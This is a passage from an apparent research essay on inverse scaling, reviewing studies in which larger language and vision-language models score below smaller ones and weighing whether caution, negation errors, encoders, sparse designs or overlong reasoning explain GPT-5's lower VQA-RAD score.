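A cleaner experiment would take untuned models of several sizes from one family, give them all the same post-training, and test them with several prompts. But the same training could affect a small model more than a large one, so the experiment would measure the effect of size only under that training method. Repeating it with a second method would test whether the effect holds more generally.

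Outsiders cannot retrain GPT-5, but they can change the prompt. They could ask both GPT-5 models the VQA-RAD questions again, state that a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" count equally as errors, and ask for the most likely answer. If GPT-5 scored lower because it was too cautious about answering "yes", the instruction should change some of its answers from "no" to "yes" and narrow the gap between the models. If the answers stayed the same, it could mean either that GPT-5 had not been cautious or that it did not follow the instruction.

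## Other reasons a larger model can lose to a smaller one

Years before the GPT-5 result, researchers knew of tests on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. They call this pattern inverse scaling, and most of their explanations do not involve caution.

### From TruthfulQA to the Inverse Scaling Prize

A larger model can also lose because it reproduces its training text more accurately, including the false beliefs in it. An early example is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

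TruthfulQA's scoring counts "I don't know" as truthful, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. The larger models gave more informative answers and lost points by giving false ones, not by being cautious. Fewer non-answers cannot fully explain their lower scores, because they also did worse on a multiple-choice version. The trend did not hold in Shen's tests of newer models, where accuracy rose with size in every family.

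In 2022 the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, asked for more examples. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example | Typical error of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Strong memory of familiar text | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | Writing "fonder" |
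| Imitation of human mistakes | Judge a valid logical argument that people often reject | Rejecting it |
| An easier task that resembles the real one | Say whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or of pigeon | Ignoring "not" and choosing "dog" |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet won | Judging by the outcome |

The results on the logic task look most like a response bias. The correct answer to every question is "Yes", and in most model families the smaller models scored near 100% and the larger ones near 0%. A tendency to answer "No" could explain the whole reversal, even if the larger models understood the logic just as well. The task would need questions whose correct answer is "No" to distinguish this bias from weaker understanding.

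Many of these trends turned upward again in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Accuracy kept falling with size on only four of the 11 tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. They suggested that medium-sized models are good enough to do the easier, wrong task, while the largest can ignore it and do the right one. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the four remaining trends flat or U-shaped.

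Even when performance follows a U-shaped curve, the largest model can still score below a smaller one. McKenzie and colleagues report that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on three of the six tasks. Ameya Prabhu, one of the contest's organisers, cautioned in *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, published in Communications of the ACM, that only some tasks showed the upturn. If the original labels are right, the GPT-5 family shows the opposite pattern on VQA-RAD, where accuracy rises from nano to mini and then falls. Performance also rose and then fell on one contest task, which tested whether models obeyed instructions hidden in a text.

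### Size reversals in ordinary image tests

The contest tasks are artificial, and people submitted them because larger models failed them. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for reversals in ordinary tests of vision-language models. They gave 19 open models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2) the same 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, to be answered without step-by-step reasoning.

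The benchmarks divide their questions into categories, such as jigsaw puzzles or organic chemistry. In every category with at least 20 questions, the researchers compared each pair of models from the same family. They counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger one got right (b − c in McNemar's test). If the result was five or more, they called it a reversal.

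Reversals occurred in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), while the larger model had a net advantage of at least five questions in 47.9%. Between the smallest and largest models of a family, reversals occurred in nine of 666 comparisons (1.4%), with none between InternVL3.5's 1-billion and 241-billion-parameter models. The 666 comparisons exclude Molmo 2, which has only two sizes. Its 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion one in 20 of 222 comparisons, and including these would raise the rate to 3.3%, close to the overall rate.

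Many of the 375 reversals could be due to chance. By a one-sided McNemar's test, 133 had a p-value below 0.05 before correction for multiple comparisons. After correction for all 10,434 comparisons, only 16 remained significant, compared with 2,478 significant advantages for the larger model. GPT-5-mini's net advantage of ten questions on VQA-RAD would count as a reversal here. Of the 76 reversals with a net advantage of eight to ten questions, 19 had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after the full correction. Comparing many models on many tests is likely to produce some gaps like the one on VQA-RAD.

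Other reversals are too large to dismiss as noise. On the 1,901 questions of BLINK, a test of visual perception, Molmo 2 4B scored 63.5% and Molmo 2 8B scored 59.3%. The gap is about the same size as GPT-5's reported loss, but with so many questions the margin of error is only about three points, even if we treat the scores as independent. The table shows some of the clearest reversals in single categories.

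| Questions | Smaller model | Larger model | Only smaller right | Only larger right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzles (150) | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-32B | 44 | 11 |
| Several views of a scene (133) | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | 38 | 8 |
| Basic economics (71) | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 3 |
| Celebrities, yes/no (340) | InternVL3.5-8B | InternVL3.5-14B | 31 | 6 |
| Medical understanding (100) | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-32B | 16 | 3 |

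On the medical questions, Qwen3-VL-4B beat all four larger models in its family by 12 or 13 points. All four comparisons use the same answers from the 4B model, so they may reflect one unusually good result rather than four separate failures. Byun and colleagues found that larger Qwen3-VL models were at least as confident as smaller ones on VQA-RAD, so a large Qwen model's loss on medical images is no reason to assume it answered cautiously.

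Saxena and colleagues also checked whether the larger models' answers were wrong. Three of the researchers reviewed 127 questions from the reversals, and by majority vote they judged 84% to be genuine errors. In the rest, the reference answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous. The true share of genuine errors may be higher, because the researchers deliberately included many questions that an automatic judge had flagged as doubtful. But a genuine error could have any cause, including a cautious "no". The researchers had also removed empty and unusable replies beforehand, so the review doesn't measure how often a larger model lost points by giving no answer.

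They then reran both models in each reversal with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The median net advantage of the smaller model fell from eight questions to zero, but 96 of the 375 reversals remained. In 101 cases, the larger model now led by at least five questions. Some of this change came from the smaller models, whose accuracy fell in 251 cases. The researchers had picked the 375 cases because the smaller model did well with the first prompt, so its advantage would probably have shrunk with any new prompt.

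The reversals persisted most often on tests of perception. About 42% remained on BLINK and 49% on MME, which asks yes/no questions about images, but only 8% remained on the test questions of MMMU, which require university-level knowledge. VQA-RAD is closer to BLINK and MME, so Wang and colleagues' step-by-step prompt might not have prevented a reversal there.

The experiments did not include VQA-RAD, closed models such as GPT-5, or any measure of confidence, so caution could still explain some individual errors. For example, when asked whether an actor in a picture was Arnold Schwarzenegger, InternVL3.5-8B correctly answered "yes" and the 14B model answered "no". The researchers call this a failure to recognise him, but a reluctance to identify people would produce the same answer. Counting each model's "yes" and "no" answers on the celebrity questions would help to distinguish between these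 explanations.

### Attractive wrong answers

Saxena and colleagues suggest that larger models may lose because they are more likely to choose plausible but wrong options, particularly on questions that require specialist knowledge, but they did not test this. They changed the order of the options in six of the strongest reversals, and the smaller model stayed ahead every time. In new runs of the jigsaw questions, however, reversing the two options cut Qwen3-VL-4B's net advantage over the 32B model from 30 questions to nine.

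Attraction to a popular wrong option can explain few errors on the closed questions of VQA-RAD, where the only options are "yes" and "no". On tests with more options, a researcher could check for it by replacing the most popular wrong option with an implausible one. If the larger model chose the original option with high confidence but answers correctly after the replacement, attraction explains the error better than caution does. A cautious model should have low confidence or favour the option that asserts least.

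A question can also mislead a model by resembling a simpler one. For *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to add negations to questions about images, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" Each question had two possible answers, and the negation reversed which was correct. They tested 20 models from seven families on 7,379 such questions. In the Cambrian family, accuracy fell from 55.7% at 8 billion parameters to 50.3% at 13 billion, then rose to 59.9% at 34 billion.

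The proposed explanation for this U shape is that smaller models often answer as if the word "not" were absent. As these models get better at the original question, they choose the wrong answer to the negated one more often. Accuracy recovers once a model is large enough to handle the negation correctly.

The published scores allow a rough check. Let A be a model's accuracy on the original questions and q the share of negated questions on which it takes the negation into account. If q does not depend on whether the model knows the answer, its accuracy on the negated questions is

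$$N = qA + (1-q)(1-A).$$

Cambrian-8B and Cambrian-13B had almost the same accuracy on the original questions (83.8% and 83.6%), so better image reading cannot explain the drop from 8B to 13B. The formula gives a q of 58% for the 8B model, 50% for the 13B model and 63% for the 34B model. In LLaVA-1.5, q fell from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 30% at 13 billion. The 13B models in both families apparently handled negation worse than the smaller ones, perhaps because of their training. Four of the seven families improved at every step in size, so the U shape is not a general rule.

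Reversed questions can separate caution from a preference for the word "no", and they would also reveal a missed negation. A model that ignores the negation gives the same answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Is there no pneumothorax?", but whether that answer is yes or no depends on the image. A model that is reluctant to report disease changes its answer between the two questions.

### Image encoders and training data

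Models in one family can differ in their image encoders as well as in the size of their language component. InternVL3.5 models with up to 30 billion parameters have an image encoder of about 300 million parameters, while the two largest have one of 5.5 billion. The 4B and 8B Qwen3-VL models also have different encoders. A larger model could lose to a smaller one if its encoder were worse or worked less well with its language component.

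The results of Saxena and colleagues suggest that this is not the main cause. In 271 of the 375 reversals, both models had an encoder of the same type and size. Each pair of models gave 222 comparisons, and reversals occurred in 4.5% of comparisons between models with the same kind of encoder and 2.3% of those between models with different ones. The pairs with different encoders also include most of the widest gaps in model size, which may explain part of the difference. But in every InternVL reversal with different encoders, the losing model had the larger encoder.

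All Gemma 3 models share one fixed encoder, so the family's 26 reversals must have come from something else, such as the language component or the training. Saxena and colleagues mention differences in training data as a possible cause, but they could not isolate the effect of these differences because other developers had already trained the models. The MedGemma reversal appeared only after medical training, which makes training data a plausible cause in radiology.

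Poor image reading would lower GPT-5's d′ on VQA-RAD, while caution would mainly raise its criterion c. A gap in training data might affect only some kinds of image. For example, GPT-5 might lose to a smaller model on head scans but not on chest X-rays, with both false "yes" and false "no" answers. A general bias towards "no" should affect all three body regions.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. This sparse design lets developers add parameters without a matching increase in computation. It also makes "larger" ambiguous, because a model can have more parameters than another but use fewer for each token. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than the dense 4B model, which uses all of its parameters. On the jigsaw questions, the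 4B model scored 84% and the 30B model 60%.

Sparse designs cannot explain most of the reversals, because 193 of the 375 involve only dense models. By the same calculation as for the encoders, reversals occurred in 3.5% of comparisons between dense models and in 3.7% of those with at least one sparse model. The rate was 6.1% where the nominally larger model used less than twice as many parameters per token as the smaller one. In some "size reversals", therefore, the two models do similar amounts of computation, or the larger one does less.

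The sparse model InternVL3.5-30B-A3B had to pick the real photograph out of four images, and in a repeat run it was right only 2.3% of the time. The 2B model scored 23.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that merely lacked the skill should also have scored about 25%, so the sparse model must have systematically chosen wrong images or given replies that the scoring did not accept. If it mostly declined to choose, caution would explain its low score, and reading its saved replies would show whether it did.

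Comparing other sparse models with dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token is a useful test. Caution is unlikely to explain a sparse model's loss if its confidence is normal or high and it neither abstains more often nor favours the safer answer more than the dense model does. Outsiders can't make this comparison for GPT-5 because OpenAI does not publish its parameter counts.

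### Long answers that go wrong

Hakim (April 2026) argues in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that larger models can lose because they write too much. Hakim tested 31 text models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems (7.7%), by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

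Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models, using three kinds of prompt. The small models' scores in the last two rows are calculated from the published gaps and changes.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Final answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

Asking for brevity cut the gap by two thirds. Any new prompt would probably have narrowed it somewhat, since the problems were chosen because the large models did poorly on them with the standard prompt. Hakim also acknowledges that he chose the large models partly because they seemed prone to overlong answers, so the effect on other models may be smaller.

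Even a real effect of the prompt could have several causes. The large models might have reasoned their way to a wrong answer. They might have reached the limit of 512 tokens per reply before finishing. Or the scoring program might have failed to find a correct answer in a long reply and marked it wrong.

The length limit cannot explain most of the large models' errors. With the standard prompt, their median reply was 197 tokens long, so fewer than half of the replies can have reached the limit, yet about 60% were wrong. Their mean reply length was 202 tokens, close to the median, which suggests that very long replies were uncommon.

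Answer extraction is a more serious problem, because the brief prompt often changed the requested format as well as the length. On the three multiple-choice tests, the standard prompt was only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief prompt asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation. A large model that answered the standard prompt correctly in words, without a letter, could have been marked wrong there and right on the brief prompt. The results for each test fit this explanation quite well. Positive gaps favour the small models.

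| Test | Problems | Format in standard prompt | Standard gap | Brief gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 28 | None | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | None | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 11 | None | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13 | None | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 34 | Only "Yes" or "No" | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The gap shrank or reversed on every test except BoolQ, where the standard prompt already specified the format. Hakim attributes this exception to BoolQ requiring models to combine information from several sentences, which makes longer answers useful. He also checked 200 random replies and found that the program had extracted 98.5% of the answers correctly. This suggests that extraction usually works, but errors could still be common on the 115 problems, which were selected because the large models scored low on them.

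GSM8K gives the best evidence that length itself matters, because its brief prompt limited the solution to 50 words without asking for a new answer format. But it contributed only 13 problems, and the program looked for numbers after an equals sign, which may appear many times in a long solution. The experiment shows that prompt wording can reverse the order of model sizes, but not that overlong reasoning was the reason. Researchers could test that by adding a request for the letter to the standard prompt without limiting the length, or by having people read the original replies.

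Wang and colleagues asked for the final letter in a separate message, so a length limit or faulty extraction probably did not cause the GPT-5 result. Overlong reasoning may have. If so, GPT-5's saved reasoning should often show a switch from the correct answer to a wrong one, about as often to "yes" as to "no". If caution were the cause, most of these switches should be from "yes" to "no".

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

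Longer reasoning can also make a single model less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to show this. In one, the model had to count the fruits in a prompt that described two, such as an apple and an orange, and included irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer was always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length.

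The researchers varied the length of reasoning either by asking for a certain amount or by sampling five answers to the same question and ranking them by length. With the second method, on questions with five irrelevant statements, the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. The drop did not appear with the first method. The second method cannot show that length caused the errors, because confusion may make a model write more. Claude Opus 4 did worse under both methods, so the evidence that longer reasoning causes errors is stronger for that model.

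OpenAI's o3 was more stable on this task, but it often got the simple counting question wrong when the researchers worded it to resemble a famous paradox. Adding more irrelevant statements, which made the resemblance less obvious, improved o3's accuracy when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

These effects depended heavily on the task. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, and the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks showed hardly any decline. The failures that appear in larger models therefore seem to differ from those that appear with longer reasoning. A VQA-RAD prompt also contains little irrelevant text, so it has fewer distractions than the counting task.

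Overlong reasoning could still matter if GPT-5 reasoned for longer than GPT-5-mini. To test this, a researcher could run both models on VQA-RAD at several reasoning settings and record reasoning length and the share of "no" answers. If GPT-5 caught up at the lower settings while its share of "no" answers stayed the same, overlong reasoning would explain the loss better than caution. If its share of "no" answers grew and its accuracy fell as it reasoned for longer, both explanations could be right, because the extra reasoning would have made the model cautious.
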